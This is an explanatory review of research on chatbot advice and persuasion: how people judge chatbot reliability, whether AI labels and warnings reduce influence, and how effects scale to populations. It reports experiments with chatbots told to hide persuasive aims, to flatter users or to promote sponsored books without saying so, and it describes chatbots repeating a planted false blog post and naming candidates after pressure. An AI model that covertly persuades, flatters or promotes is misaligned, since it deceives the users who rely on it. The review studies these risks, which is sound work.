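| 71% | 63% | 54% |
| 59% | 55% | 52% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

In the dots task, people got 71% right, so the more accurate adviser agreed with them about nine points more often than the less accurate one, and they had around a hundred rounds with each adviser to notice the difference. Someone who is only guessing can't learn how accurate an adviser is from how often they agree. Pescetelli and Yeung argue that people judge advisers better by giving more weight to answers they are sure of. If you are 80% sure and the adviser disagrees, there is a 20% chance that the adviser is right, so you should trust them slightly less. If you are nearly certain, your trust should fall much further.

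Students in the study by Jones and colleagues had little except the quality of the chatbot's arguments to tell them whether it was reliable. They were right about exactly half of the first four questions, and the chatbot agreed with them on exactly half, whether it was always right or always wrong. They were also about as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones. The result is therefore close to a worst case, and people who know something about a topic should do better.

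Even a little knowledge may not be enough to tell which adviser is more accurate, though. In *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy* (Jaquiery and Yeung, 2024), participants got to know two computerised advisers and then chose which to consult. Without feedback, they picked the more accurate one 57% of the time on the dots task, but only 45% of the time, no better than chance, on questions about the dates of historical events. On the date questions, participants themselves were right only 59% of the time and had just 15 rounds with each adviser. With feedback on the dates, they picked the more accurate adviser 67% of the time.

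If users judge a chatbot by how often it agrees with them, a sycophantic one would also seem reliable, however little it knew. Without feedback, people in the same study preferred advisers who tended to agree with them, choosing them 61% of the time on the dots task and 63% on the dates task. The preference disappeared when people got feedback on the dates task.

How easily people notice bad advice also depends on the form of the answer. Yaniv and Kleinberger asked people to estimate the year of an event, and an adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is obviously ignorant. A wrong choice between two options never looks that absurd. A chatbot can also give plausible reasons for a poor answer, which the advisers in these older experiments could not do.

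### Which real questions come with an answer?

Users test some advice almost immediately. If a chatbot writes code that doesn't run, the programmer gets an error message within seconds, and a driver with wrong directions ends up on the wrong street. But this feedback is incomplete, because code can run and still contain a security flaw.

Other advice takes months or years to test, and the result may still be unclear. Someone who follows a chatbot's suggestions for a job application and doesn't get the job can't tell whether the advice was bad or another candidate was better. Much health advice has the same problem, since a cold goes away whether or not the remedy works. Many questions about history, politics or other people's motives never get a decisive answer. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, which puts them near the bottom row of the table above. They can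 look an answer up, but in the Penn State experiment with false health advice, about half of those offered a fact-checking button ignored it.

It isn't clear whether people apply what they learn about a chatbot's reliability on one kind of question to other kinds. A programmer who sees a chatbot write working code every day might trust it too much on medieval history. In the experiments, a good record made later falsehoods more persuasive, but all the questions were of the same general kind.

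The experiments differ from ordinary use in other ways. The first three used psychology students at one American university, and the fourth gave everyone feedback, so the finding that people need feedback rests entirely on those students. Nobody earned money for right answers, which may have made participants less careful. Participants had five short chats in one sitting, whereas an ordinary user might have hundreds over a year and catch the chatbot contradicting itself or hear from a friend that it was wrong. Feedback in the experiments was either completely authoritative or absent. In ordinary use, it is often a news article or a colleague's opinion, and the user must decide whether to believe it. Sometimes it comes from the chatbot itself. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) examined what happens when a chatbot corrects a single error of its own, and lists repeated mistakes as an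 open question.

Real chatbots are also rarely wrong four times in a row. Suppose one is right 95% of the time. A user who checks every answer will reasonably learn to trust it, but they can't tell from its record which of the next 20 answers is likely to be false.

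## Does telling people that a chatbot is biased or manipulative protect them?

Users rarely see the right answer after taking a chatbot's advice, so experience may not teach them to be careful. A warning could alert them in advance, but how well it protects them depends on its content. In several experiments, people who learned that a chatbot might be trying to change their political opinions moved less towards its side, about half as far in the clearest case. Learning only that it was an AI, or that it could make mistakes, did little to reduce its influence. Distrust can also do harm when the chatbot is right. In one experiment, where a chatbot was correcting people's misconceptions, those warned about political bias kept more of them.

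### Labelling a chatbot as an AI

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested such a label with 1,500 British adults in the week before the rule took effect. Participants rated their support for one of 60 policies from 0 to 100, exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-5.6, to use facts and evidence and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade.

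Support rose by 12.6 points when the chat had no label and by 13.1 points when a badge and a banner identified the chatbot as an AI. After adjustment for initial support, the two groups were almost identical, and the margin of error ruled out the label reducing the chatbot's effect by more than about two points. Of those who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it, but it gave people little new information, since at least 98% of participants in every group knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who had seen no label thought they remembered one.

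That can't be the whole explanation, because labels also made no difference when people did learn something new from them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Only 31% of readers thought an AI had written the message when it had no label, compared with about 95% when the label said so. Yet the messages raised support by 9.7 points on average, and they were about equally persuasive whether the researchers attributed them to an AI, a human policy expert or nobody. For older readers, though, the AI label made messages slightly less persuasive than the human label did. The AI label described the author as an "expert" model, which may have offset any distrust.

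Beliefs about facts show a similar pattern. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, people's belief in a conspiracy theory fell by about 10 points after a chatbot argued against it. The drop did not differ significantly between people who thought they were talking to an AI and those who thought they were talking to a human expert. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, which also compared "AI" and "human" labels, concludes that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI, so the label may make them less persuasive in some settings. But an AI label gives people no particular reason to think an argument is slanted or a fact is false.

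### Disclosing an instruction to persuade

A third group in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment saw the same AI label plus the sentence "This chatbot is instructed to change your opinion." The notice also named the position the chatbot would argue for, revealed that it had instructions to hide its goal, and quoted some of those instructions. Support for the policy rose by 6.3 points in this group, about half as much as in the other two. The disclosure was estimated to reduce persuasion for all 60 policies.

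People who saw the disclosure rated the conversation as more manipulative than people who didn't, and reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads. They weren't noticeably angrier and didn't leave early, and they sent slightly more messages. They also thought worse of the campaign supposedly behind the chatbot and favoured stronger penalties for it.

The disclosure combined several pieces of information, so it isn't clear which of them mattered. Some people may have minded the instruction to hide the persuasion attempt more than the attempt itself. A vaguer warning can also work. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told people that LLMs can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that they sometimes make honest mistakes, and that people can also prompt them to persuade or manipulate. The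 warning didn't mention the chatbot that participants were about to use.

In two experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed politics with a chatbot that usually argued against their initial view. A general warning about the chatbot reduced the change in their views by an estimated 48%. In the second experiment, some people also learned which side the chatbot would take, but this made no significant difference. The reduction was 3.5 points for them and 3.2 points for people who received only the general warning.

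The 48% figure depends on how the researchers averaged their results. The warning reduced the average shift by 2.1 points, about a quarter of the 8.4-point shift without a warning. The two calculations weight the topics differently. Some of the 8.4 points may also be regression to the mean, because people with strong initial views always heard the opposite case. That makes it harder to estimate what share of the persuasion the warning prevented, but the comparison between people who did and didn't see the warning is still fair.

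Trust in AI in general fell by only 0.8 points out of 100, which was not statistically significant. So people can become more careful in one conversation without turning against chatbots altogether. These experiments did not test whether people also became better at telling good arguments from bad ones.

There is also evidence that disclosing an intention to persuade is not enough to protect people. The chatbot in *Just the Facts* still talked people out of conspiracy theories when they knew beforehand that it would try. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, people were also persuaded despite knowing that the chatbots were trying to persuade them. Those experiments had no unwarned group, so they show only that people who know a chatbot's aim can still be persuaded a good deal.

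One possible reason for the conflict is that conspiracy theories are about facts. Someone who knows that a chatbot is trying to persuade them may still have no answer to a specific piece of evidence, whereas on a policy question they can always give more weight to other considerations. Orchinik and Rand caution that warnings may work differently for factual beliefs. Another possibility is that people find an open attempt to change their minds less sinister than a hidden one. No experiment has separated these two explanations. The strongest evidence that warnings work comes from studies of policy opinions, which leaves a large gap in the evidence on false factual claims.

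### Distrust of a chatbot that is right

The experiments on policy opinions can't show whether resisting the chatbot was good, since most of the policies had reasonable arguments on both sides. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied a case where resisting probably wasn't good. They recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with the consensus among academic economists on at least one question. Some believed, for example, that tax cuts pay for themselves or that trade deficits make a country poorer. GPT-4.1, instructed to be truthful, then argued for the economists' view over three rounds of conversation.

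Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards sources on the other side of politics from their own. A stronger version of this warning also discussed the political ties of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and showed Democrats a photograph of him with Donald Trump and Republicans a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi.

| Message before the conversation | Fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
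|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Training data leans towards the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, with Altman's political ties and photograph | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced the chatbot's correction of misconceptions by 28%, and the milder one reduced it by 23%. Among people who had firmly believed a misconception, 34.4% of those who saw no warning abandoned it completely, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger warning. A fourth group read that models can have biases that AI companies try to correct, with no mention of a political party. This message reduced persuasion significantly less than either partisan warning.

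Democrats and Republicans were told opposite things about the same model, and the warning's effect did not differ to a statistically significant degree between them. The warning therefore didn't have to be accurate to make people resist the chatbot. Those who saw the stronger warning didn't ignore the chatbot, but wrote more and argued more in defense of beliefs that most economists think are wrong.

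A warning is most useful if it reduces the influence of false claims more than that of true ones. Suppose a chatbot is right in 90 conversations out of 100, and each conversation moves someone's belief by 10 points towards whatever it argues. A warning that halves every shift prevents a total of 50 points of movement towards falsehoods, but also 450 points towards the truth. When true and false claims are equally persuasive, a warning that weakens both equally helps only if the chatbot is wrong more than half the time. Such a warning is well worth having for a chatbot that someone has instructed to mislead, but it could do more harm than good for an ordinary chatbot that makes occasional mistakes.

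The total matters less if false beliefs do much more harm than true ones do good. Someone who wrongly believes that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy may die as a result, while many correct answers only satisfy a minor curiosity. But the example shows why a fall in persuasion doesn't by itself prove that people are better protected.

### Lower trust without less influence

Some warnings change people's opinion of a chatbot more clearly than they change its influence on their judgement. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives, such as a time they had excluded someone, with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had told it to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner saying only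 that the chatbot was an AI. The third group's banner warned that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the fourth group's added that this had harmed people's relationships and well-being.

The two banners about sycophancy made people trust the chatbot less and consider it less objective, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw a banner were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw no label, and about as willing to apologise or make amends. Neither banner made people feel less understood or cared for, which may be why the chatbot's approval still influenced them. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people may accept that sycophancy affects others while doubting that it affects them.

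The contrast between trust and influence is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The two sycophancy warnings reduced people's certainty that they were right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but both were only slightly smaller than the 0.11 effect on perceived objectivity, which was. The researchers had decided in advance to dismiss only effects they could show were below 0.15, and the margins of error here extended to 0.19 and 0.20, so the result for certainty is inconclusive by that standard. There is better evidence that the stronger warning had no effect on willingness to make amends. Everyone talked to the same sycophantic model, so the experiment also doesn't show how much influence a label could have removed.

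Sponsorship labels have a similar weakness. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book when the chatbot promoted these books without disclosing it. When people learned at the start that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label, 55.5% chose one. The difference was not statistically significant. The average score for identifying the promoted books was 35.1% with the warning and labels, compared with 17.9% without them, so many people still didn't connect the labels with what the chatbot was doing.

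The margin of error allows for a drop of up to about 12 points. The chatbot had raised the share of people picking a sponsored book about 41 points above the 20% expected by chance, so even a 12-point drop would have removed less than a third of its influence. The comparison is also imperfect because the two versions ran about three weeks apart, with separate groups of participants. The shoppers also had little reason to resist, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and were no worse than the others. Someone who noticed the label could reasonably still want the book.

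After the experiment, the researchers revealed which books had been sponsored and let people swap their book for a dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points, whether or not they had seen the labels. This suggests the labels hadn't told people everything important about the chatbot's role, because if they had, the full explanation should have had less effect on the people who saw them.

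People can also notice bias without a warning, but this doesn't seem to protect them much either. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Americans consult a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5. Participants gave their opinions on obscure political topics and divided a city budget between four services. Opinions and budgets often moved in the direction of the model's bias, even among supporters of the other party. For example, Democrats who consulted the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points on average. About 54% of people with a biased model recognised the bias afterwards, but the researchers found no sign that it had influenced them less than those who didn't.

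This is weak evidence that awareness is useless. Only about 100 people recognised the bias, and the researchers say the sample may have been too small to detect a benefit. More importantly, the researchers did not assign people to notice it. A more strongly biased model would be easier to catch and more influential, which could hide any protection that noticing gave. People may also have noticed the bias only when asked about it in the survey, after they had changed their answers. In the same study, people who said they knew more about AI than most were influenced a little less on some questions, but that result has similar problems.

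In Wei, Qu and colleagues' *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), 24 people argued with a chatbot while wearing a virtual reality headset. Halfway through, the researchers told them that the chatbot could read their heart rate and pupil size. Participants then rated the chatbot as less persuasive, but their attitudes moved about as far as before. Since everyone learned this at the same point, the lower ratings may have come from boredom or fatigue. Even so, the result is another reason not to judge a warning by what people say about the chatbot, because an argument can change people's attitudes even when they think poorly of it.

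### Notices that a chatbot can make mistakes

The most familiar warning is the small print under a chatbot's text box. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025), in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, tested the wording that ChatGPT used: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." In their first experiment, 603 Americans read either an unrelated article or a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT's help, that argued for "trickle-down" economics, the idea that tax cuts for companies and the rich end up benefiting everyone. People who read the one-sided article agreed more with statements supporting that idea, and the notice did not significantly reduce this effect.

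A longer warning did no better. It explained that AI can reproduce human biases and make completely false claims, because it can't tell accurate information from inaccurate information. People who read the warning trusted AI-generated information less, but the article still influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers corrected the article's claims after people had read them, which reduced the article's influence. Only the correction and the longer warning together removed it entirely. The warning may have made people more willing to accept the correction.

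A general notice worked better in Nahar, Seo and colleagues' *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), in which 419 people rated the accuracy of 18 ChatGPT answers on a scale of 1 to 5. The researchers had asked ChatGPT for three versions of each answer, one true, one subtly false and one obviously false. One true answer gave a colour as white, while the false versions changed it to pale violet and neon green. About half the participants saw a notice next to each answer saying that it might contain inaccurate information.

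| Answer | Average accuracy rating without the notice | With the notice |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obviously false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The notice lowered ratings of false answers without affecting those of true ones, as a good warning should, but the effects were small. Even with the notice, people recognised only about 32% of the subtle falsehoods and 57% of the obvious ones. The notice also didn't make them less likely to "like" or share the false answers.

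The two studies differ in when participants saw the notice and what they were asked to do. Nahar and colleagues asked people to judge the accuracy of each answer while the notice was visible. Spearing and colleagues showed people the notice only after they had finished reading the article, then asked for their views on the economy. A reminder to think about accuracy may have to come while someone is deciding whether to believe a claim. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that detect manipulation by chatbots, describes earlier research that supports this. Across five studies with 7,286 people, training about emotional manipulation helped people recognise the tactic, but it made them better at telling true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to consider accuracy.

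### Does recognising persuasion cause resistance?

The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994, offers an explanation for many of these results. According to the model, once people recognise a message as an attempt to influence them, they interpret it differently, considering both the claim and why the speaker is making it. Related research on forewarning adds that people who expect a persuasion attempt start thinking of counterarguments.

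If this theory is right, a warning should work only if it tells people about a motive they hadn't already recognised, they connect that motive with what they are reading, and they have some knowledge or skill to argue back with. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr fits the theory well. The AI label neither made people more aware that someone had tried to persuade them nor reduced persuasion. The disclosure of intent raised that awareness by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale and halved persuasion. The theory also helps explain why Orchinik and Rand gained little by naming the chatbot's side, since people who are already looking for a slant can usually tell which side it favours from the first reply.

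The theory can also explain why warnings about sycophancy have so little effect. Wary users can look for flaws in a chatbot's argument for a policy, but when it tells them they were already right, they would have to argue against their own view.

The shopping experiment is a harder case, because the warning did reveal a motive. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw "Sponsored" as a fact about the book and didn't apply it to the chatbot's arguments. Their analysis of the conversations supports this, since the tactics most strongly linked to choosing a sponsored book were adding caveats to the other books and describing them flatly. A label on the promoted book doesn't draw attention to what the chatbot leaves out about the others. The chatbot also occasionally used the sponsorship to promote the book, by presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality.

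*Just the Facts* is harder to reconcile with this theory, since forewarning people didn't stop the chatbot from persuading them. They may have had no counterarguments to its evidence, but the theory can explain any result after the fact if every failed warning means that people didn't make the connection or had nothing to argue with. It would be more convincing if researchers first measured how much people knew about a topic and then predicted who would benefit from a warning. DiGiuseppe and Robison checked something close to this and found that the effect of their warning did not depend on how much people said they knew about the topic.

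The evidence that counterarguing causes the resistance is also incomplete. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr asked people about their counterarguments after asking about their attitudes, so someone whose opinion hadn't changed might have inferred that they had argued back. DiGiuseppe and Robison's transcripts are better evidence because they show what people wrote during the conversation. But people may have argued because they had already decided not to believe the chatbot.

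A demand effect is also possible. Someone who has just read that a chatbot is trying to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded, and may report a smaller change than they felt. In one of Orchinik and Rand's experiments, people also chose which of two charities should receive a $100 donation. A choice about real money is less likely to reflect a wish to save face, but the main result combines that choice with answers to four attitude questions.

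### Warnings about lying

These warnings describe the chatbot as an AI, a persuader, a biased source, a flatterer or an error-prone tool. No experiment randomly assigned people to receive either no warning or a warning that the chatbot had been instructed to state falsehoods. Orchinik and Rand came closest with a warning that mentioned both inaccuracy and manipulation, but they tested it on political attitudes. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure may even have made the chatbot's claims more credible, because it said the chatbot would use "facts, evidence, data points, and expert opinions" without suggesting that any of them might be false.

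In the experiments where chatbots lied, participants usually got a mild caution at most, such as the advice to think critically in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, but the chatbots still misled many of them. These experiments had no comparison group that got no caution, so they can't show how many more people would have been misled without it. In the chemtrails experiments, the notice about fabricated claims came only after the conversation and together with a rebuttal, so its own effect is unknown.

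Research on sources other than chatbots offers indirect evidence. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, studied attacks on the credibility of people and media outlets that had spread misinformation. According to a summary by Spearing and colleagues, pointing out a source's conflict of interest or poor record made people rely less on its false claims. Spearing and colleagues also cite a study by Connor Desai and Reimers in which corrections worked equally well whether they blamed the misinformation on deliberate deception or on an honest mistake.

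That might mean calling a chatbot a liar adds little to saying it is wrong. But a correction identifies the false claim, so the listener hardly needs to know why the speaker made it. An advance warning can't do that, so users have to work out which answers to doubt, and that depends on whether the chatbot is making honest mistakes or lying deliberately. The reason for the falsehoods may therefore matter more in a warning than in a correction, although nobody has tested this with chatbots.

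A specific warning also has to come from someone who knows about the instructions and is willing to reveal them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that whoever deploys a chatbot could misrepresent its purpose, and argue that disclosures should be binding and open to audit. They also expect that a disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, which an experiment with a single conversation can't measure. General warnings don't depend on the honesty of the person behind the chatbot, but people will also see them on chatbots that aren't biased or manipulative, and may discount accurate answers.

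## Why might an effect found in an experiment shrink or grow in a whole population?

To be persuaded, a person must first encounter a message (exposure) and then be moved by it (acceptance). Experiments with chatbots mostly measure acceptance, because the researchers supply the exposure. Outside an experiment, most people never encounter a given false claim, so its effect on a whole population is usually much smaller than its effect on a participant. The population effect could still become large if many people rely on chatbots every day and for many subjects.

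The simplest estimate multiplies the share of people who see the message by its average effect in the experiment, as in the earlier town example. This assumes that the people who see the message are as easy to persuade as the participants were, which may be wrong. In the conspiracy experiments, frequent AI users, who are the most likely to come across a chatbot's false claims, changed their beliefs less than other people did.

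### The cost of getting people to talk

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated both steps for political campaigns. They ran two experiments with more than 10,000 people in total. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued that undocumented immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Other participants watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. The chatbot and the video each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect of each had shrunk to about 5 points five weeks later. The second experiment covered three policies and compared a newer Claude model with campaign ads of 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was no more persuasive than the ads.

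The researchers then tested what it costs to get people to talk to a chatbot. They bought ads on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat, first without payment and then for $1, and worked out the cost of recruiting people through the survey site Prolific. For comparison, they estimated the cost of unskippable YouTube ads.

| Method | Cost of one conversation or ad view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
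|---|---|---|---|
| Meta ad, no payment | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Meta ad, $1 payment | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |
| YouTube ad | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |

If a conversation has an effect of 5 points, a campaign needs 20 of them to gain one supporter, which costs about $74 at $3.68 per conversation. An ad with an effect of 0.05 points needs 2,000 views to gain one.

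The chatbot looks cheaper only because of the third column. Chen and colleagues assumed that an ad keeps 1% of its experimental effect in the real world, since people often ignore ads, but that a chatbot keeps all of its effect. The 1% was the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they surveyed. The median estimate was 14%, which would lower the cost of the YouTube ads to about $7 per persuaded voter, far below any of the chatbot figures.

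Some difference between the two is reasonable, because a person who types a message to a chatbot is paying at least a little attention. But 100% is probably too high. The researchers compared transcripts and found that people who came through Meta were less persuadable or less willing to engage than the Prolific participants. They also acknowledge that both assumptions favour the chatbot.

Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbot persuasion is harder to scale up. Of the 8,253 people who saw a Meta ad offering payment, only 73 sent the chatbot two or more messages. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and talking to all of them would gain about 5,500 votes. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes.

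However, their own figures for Meta are less discouraging. Showing the ad to 130 million adults would gain an estimated 57,000 votes, about as many per person reached as on YouTube. The advantage ordinary ads get from their scale therefore also depends on how much of their effect remains outside the experiment. If 14% remained, as the median expert estimated, the YouTube campaign would gain about 290,000 votes.

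Newer models have improved at the acceptance step. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested four models from 2025 on the same tuition policy. The models raised support by 20.3 percentage points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video of a person making the case. On the minimum wage, the models shifted opinion by 13.6 points. An ad shifted it by 5.9 points, but that figure came from the earlier study, and the researchers adjusted it for differences between the two studies' participants.

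The researchers measured these effects immediately after the conversation and did not study exposure again. If the whole advantage on the tuition policy lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third, to between $32 and $49, but ads would still be cheaper at the median expert's estimate.

These figures apply to a campaign that has to pay for every conversation. Someone who already uses a chatbot and asks it a question starts the conversation without a campaign's help, so the figures don't apply in that case.

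### Attention, fading and competing messages

Participants in experiments pay more attention than usual. Chen and colleagues told people to watch the videos carefully and did not let them skip any. A chatbot user at home can skim an answer, close the window or ask about something else, although someone who wanted the answer has a reason to read it.

Effects also fade. After five weeks, more than half of the gain in support for the tuition policy had disappeared. Similarly, about a third of the effect on preferences remained after a month in the election experiments by Lin and colleagues. How much remains depends partly on the measure. When Chen and colleagues averaged three questions about immigrants and college costs, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained at the follow-up. The effect of the teacher's video faded at about the same rate, so the loss doesn't seem to be unique to chatbots.

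Competing messages probably cause part of this fading. The chatbot argues unopposed during the conversation, but over the next five weeks participants read the news, talk to relatives and see ads from the other side. A follow-up measurement therefore already includes some effect of competition, so an estimate that subtracts for both fading and competition would count part of the loss twice.

Competition is strongest in a general election, when voters hear from both sides for months. Chen and colleagues cite Kalla and Broockman's earlier review of 49 field experiments, which found that contact from campaigns had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. A chatbot's claims may face less competition, though, because a rival campaign can't see and answer what a chatbot told someone in private, as it can with a television ad.

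Results don't always carry over even from one experiment to another. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were most persuasive when instructed to use facts and evidence. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same instruction in their first experiment and found no overall benefit. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 to 12.7 points and made little difference to the other three models. If a change of models and policies can remove an effect, the much larger change from a paid survey to everyday life could too.

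### How often people ask, and how often the answer is wrong

People are exposed to a chatbot's mistakes when they ask about the subject and get a false answer. Surveys differ on how many people ask. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that about half of American adults use chatbots and about 42% of those users search for information with them, which is roughly one adult in five. AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny* cites a National Conference on Citizenship survey in which two in five Americans had used AI tools to look for election information. The second survey's question may have covered more tools, such as the AI summaries that appear above search results.

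Error rates also differ between tests of chatbots' election answers. NPR describes an ongoing study, done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, of how seven chatbots answer the kinds of questions voters ask. In October 2026, 5.1% of all answers contained at least one clear factual error, and 10.9% contained either a clear error or a misleading claim. Answers about how to vote were worse, with 13.9% inaccurate or out of date. AFP reports that Forum AI, a company that evaluates models, found at least one factual error in almost 40% of election answers from eight models. Digital Trends' *Yet another study says AI is bad for elections* reports that the think tank Demos found errors in 34.1% of answers from five AI services in a test during Scotland's 2026 election.

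These tests used different models and questions, and probably different standards for what counts as an error. Longer answers are also more likely to contain an error. If an answer makes 20 claims and each has a 2% chance of being wrong, about a third of such answers will contain at least one error. A large share of answers can therefore contain errors even when any particular claim is unlikely to be false.

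Error rates varied widely between chatbots. In the study reported by NPR, Claude gave wrong or outdated information on one voting question in three, Copilot on one in four and ChatGPT on one in ten. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers did part of the testing through an interface meant for software developers. The researchers said a separate comparison with the ordinary website gave similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

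Many of the errors would not change anyone's opinion. For example, Claude confused a congressman with someone else and described him as a former school superintendent. Other errors could do harm without persuading anyone of anything controversial. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash gave election day as Pennsylvania's deadline for requesting a postal ballot, which is a week too late. A voter who had no date in mind would have little reason to doubt this and might miss the chance to vote.

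Chatbots do better on the best-known political falsehoods. UA.News' *Nearly 40% of chatbot responses about elections contained errors* reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, found that leading chatbots rejected common conspiracy theories about vote rigging, even when users kept insisting on them. An ordinary user is therefore much less likely to hear a chatbot argue for a conspiracy theory than a participant in an experiment where researchers told it to.

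New falsehoods are a bigger problem because chatbots that search the web may find the false story before anyone has corrected it. In late October 2026, someone circulated a video, probably altered with AI, that accused James Talarico, a Senate candidate in Texas, of sexual misconduct. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks false information, asked about the allegation, Gemini, Copilot and Google's AI search summaries repeated it. When AFP asked again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, the tools cited the fact-checkers.

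People can plant such material deliberately. Digital Trends describes a BBC journalist who spent about 20 minutes writing a false blog post that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI summaries were repeating parts of it, though Claude was not. A claim is easier to plant on a subject that nobody else has written about than on one with thousands of accurate pages. Still, a persuader who gets a claim into a chatbot's answers avoids the cost that Chen and colleagues calculated, because they don't have to recruit readers.

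Chatbots may also give advice that they first refused to give. NPR asked five of them whom to vote for, and all five declined. After two or three prompts, including one saying that the user was in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini listed candidates to fit the user's politics. These lists weren't necessarily wrong, but a voter who votes straight from one depends on every name being right.

Distrust of chatbots may make people less likely to accept their claims. In the National Conference on Citizenship survey, as reported by UA.News, 40% of people trusted AI tools on when, where and how to vote, and 60% had little or no trust that the tools would be impartial about candidates. But in several of the experiments with warnings, people who were warned trusted the chatbot less and were still influenced about as much as those who weren't.

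### An illustration with 100 million adults

A calculation with illustrative percentages shows how quickly the steps reduce the number of people affected. Suppose a country has 100 million adults and chatbots sometimes repeat one false claim.

| Step | Share of the previous row | People |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in the country | | 100,000,000 |
| Ask a chatbot about the subject | 5% | 5,000,000 |
| Get the false answer | 10% | 500,000 |
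| Change their minds | 10% | 50,000 |
| Still hold the false belief a month later | one third | about 17,000 |

After the last step, about one adult in 6,000 holds the false belief because of a chatbot. That step uses the one-third figure from Lin and colleagues, which fits only roughly because they measured how much of an average shift remained. A third of the shift could remain because a third of the people kept their new view or because everyone kept a third of the change.

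Because the steps multiply, a change to any one of them changes the result in proportion.

| Change to the example | People who still hold the false belief after a month |
|---|---|
| 1% get the false answer, not 10% | about 1,700 |
| 30% change their minds, not 10% | 50,000 |
| 40% ask, not 5% | about 133,000 |
| 40% ask and 30% change their minds | 400,000 |

The 40% matches the share of Americans who said they had looked for election information with AI tools, but few of them will have asked about any one claim. More people could also be exposed without choosing to ask. AFP reported that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a London research group, called the November 2026 midterms the first American election with AI tools built into every major technology platform.

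The share of people who change their minds depends on how much they trust the chatbot and how much they already know. A figure of 10% is probably too high for a voter's choice of party, but it may be far too low for a factual question on which someone has no firm view. In the study by Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 won most disagreements over tricky quiz questions even before it had a track record, and an assistant that has given good answers for months may be even more convincing.

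Habitual chatbot use would counteract the fading of beliefs. Suppose that chatbots convince another 50,000 people every month, and that a third of all believers keep the belief from one month to the next. The number left at the end of each month settles at 25,000, because those 25,000 plus 50,000 new believers make 75,000, and a third of them keep the belief. If chatbots instead convince another 50,000 people every week and the belief fades at the same rate, the number left at the end of each week settles at about 158,000.

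Asking a chatbot the same question again can also correct an error, because it may answer differently the next day, as the AI tools did with the Talarico allegation. Habitual use increases the effect most when the chatbot repeats the same mistake and the user has no reason to check other sources.

The number of topics also matters. If chatbots repeated 100 false claims and each followed the pattern in the first table, people would hold a total of 1.7 million false beliefs after a month, with some people holding more than one. The change on any single topic would still be hard to notice. The calculation leaves out people who pass a claim on and errors that all favour one side. It also counts a mild mistake the same as the rare delusion that ruins someone's life.

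### How far influence operations have reached

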